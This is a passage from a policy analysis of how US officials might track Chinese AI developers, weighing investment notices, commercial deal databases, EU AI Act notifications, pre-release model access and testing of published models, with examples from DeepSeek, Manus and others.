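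Even near the peak, with perfect compliance, notices would have covered about one deal in six. The share of companies covered could have been higher, because a company usually raises money several times and any of those deals could have required a notice.

There seems to be no comparable public count of American deals for 2025 or 2026, but the number would probably be low, given the figures for the whole market. According to the PitchBook data that Lazarus cites, investment in Chinese AI has been $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024, down from a peak of $23.3 billion in 2021. Government-linked investors joined fewer than ten AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025.

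DeepSeek alone has changed the funding totals for 2026. Its two rounds raised about $23 billion, roughly what the entire Chinese AI sector raised in 2021, and none of the named investors was American.

### What a notice adds to a database

Anyone can subscribe to a commercial database of deals, and the Treasury used one to estimate how many notices it would get. The case for notices therefore depends on what information they contain that these databases don't.

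The databases are better than one might expect, at least for China. In November 2026 the news service Yicai used the corporate information site Qichacha to name the investors in DeepSeek's second round before the company had announced anything. Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* also reports that DeepSeek's registered capital rose from about 16.5 million to 19.9 million yuan, so the new shares were about 17 percent of the company. At a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, that implies a round of about 105 billion yuan, almost exactly the figure that unnamed sources had given the press.

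Company records can also show when a developer began. In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, MiniMax set up two subsidiaries to research foundation models, according to the draft prospectus for its Hong Kong listing. An analyst who searched Chinese registrations for new companies of this kind would have had an earlier signal than any American investor could have supplied, though the registry entry would have shown little about what the company intended.

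A notice gives details that databases seldom have in full. Under the regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, it covers board seats, customers, the reason for investing, and the Chinese company's intermediate and ultimate parents. Databases can also be wrong because they depend heavily on press reports, whereas an investor who files must describe its own part of the deal accurately. In May 2026 Lazarus reported that a state chip fund was leading DeepSeek's first round, but Liang was the largest contributor when the round closed in June.

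Notices may also show deals that never became public, but there is little evidence either way. The Treasury could easily check how many of its first 100 notices covered deals already in PitchBook or Qichacha on the day they arrived. If 90 did, notices would mainly add detail to a list that officials could buy, whereas if only 40 did, notices would be revealing companies that nobody else was tracking.

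### Capability that spreads without a deal

Both cases also show capability moving in ways that no investment form records.

**Downloadable models.** DeepSeek published R1's trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware could run or modify it the same day. Manus built part of its product on Alibaba's models. A company that starts from a free model skips the most expensive step. A compute threshold can then mislead officials, because the company's own training may use very little compute.

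In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers to many questions. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and other institutions trained a free Qwen model on 1,000 worked answers from one of Google's models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and greatly improved the model's results on difficult mathematics. If the chips ran at 40 percent of peak speed, the training used about 10^19 operations, one ten-thousandth of the OISP's notice threshold. Alibaba had already used far more to train the base model.

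Distillation can also happen on a large scale without the consent of the stronger model's owner. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If that is right, three of the eight developers in the table were learning from an American laboratory through customer accounts, and the best record of it was in Anthropic's logs.

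**Rented computing power.** A developer can rent chips abroad without buying any, and only the newest export rules require licenses for some of this.

**People changing jobs.** Jiang Daxin was a senior research manager at Microsoft in China before he started StepFun. Before Manus launched its agent with Ji Yichao as chief scientist, Ji had published open models meant to reproduce the reasoning of OpenAI's o1. Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist in December 2025. American export law restricts how Americans may support advanced chip factories in China, but it has no similar rule for people who train language models. A duty to report every new job would be intrusive and probably unworkable. Researchers usually announce their moves and put their names on papers, so officials can follow many of them without requiring reports.

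A start-up could also combine these routes. With ten good engineers, a free model, a stronger model's answers to train on and a few weeks of rented chips, it could build something impressive before it had any outside investor. Money would matter more later, when the company had to pay for enough chips to serve millions of users, and by then the public would already know about it.

### Asking about the model instead

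Some newer rules require notice of the model itself rather than a deal. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations of training compute, or after the developer learns that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the Commission could hear of a model weeks or months before its release. The developer may argue in the notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

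The duty has applied since August 2025 to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Because it doesn't depend on American money or a merger, it is better suited to finding developers like DeepSeek and Alibaba. But DeepSeek would not have had to report R1 even if the duty had already applied, because training it used less than half the threshold amount of computation. Alibaba's largest models since late 2025 have probably crossed the threshold. A Chinese developer that serves only Chinese customers does not have to notify the Commission.

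A US executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until July 1. Lawfare's article calls the result a licensing system in practice. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell how many models officials have examined.

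Officials can use this kind of access to learn what a model can do, which they can't learn from a deal notice. But it covers American laboratories, and a developer in Hangzhou has no reason to volunteer. It would help with Chinese developers only indirectly, by showing officials what Chinese models may be able to do some months later.

| Instrument | What triggers it | When officials hear | Which of the eight it could cover |
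|---|---|---|---|
| OISP notice | An American buys a stake | Up to 30 days after closing | Perhaps Manus |
| EU AI Act notice | Training above 10^25 operations, for a model offered in the EU | Within two weeks of knowing | Probably Alibaba, and others as they grow |
| US pre-release access | An American laboratory agrees | Up to 30 days before release | None |
| Testing published models | A developer releases a downloadable model | After release | The six model developers |

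The method in the last row, testing published models, needs no filing. All six of the large-model developers have published models that anyone can download, and in September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several of DeepSeek's and found that they trailed the best American ones. Testing a published model gives no lead time for that model, but it could give some warning about the company's next one, especially if officials tested the early releases of developers they had never heard of. DeepSeek had published several models before R1, and its V2, released in May 2024, was cheap enough to start a price war in China eight months before most Americans had heard of the company.
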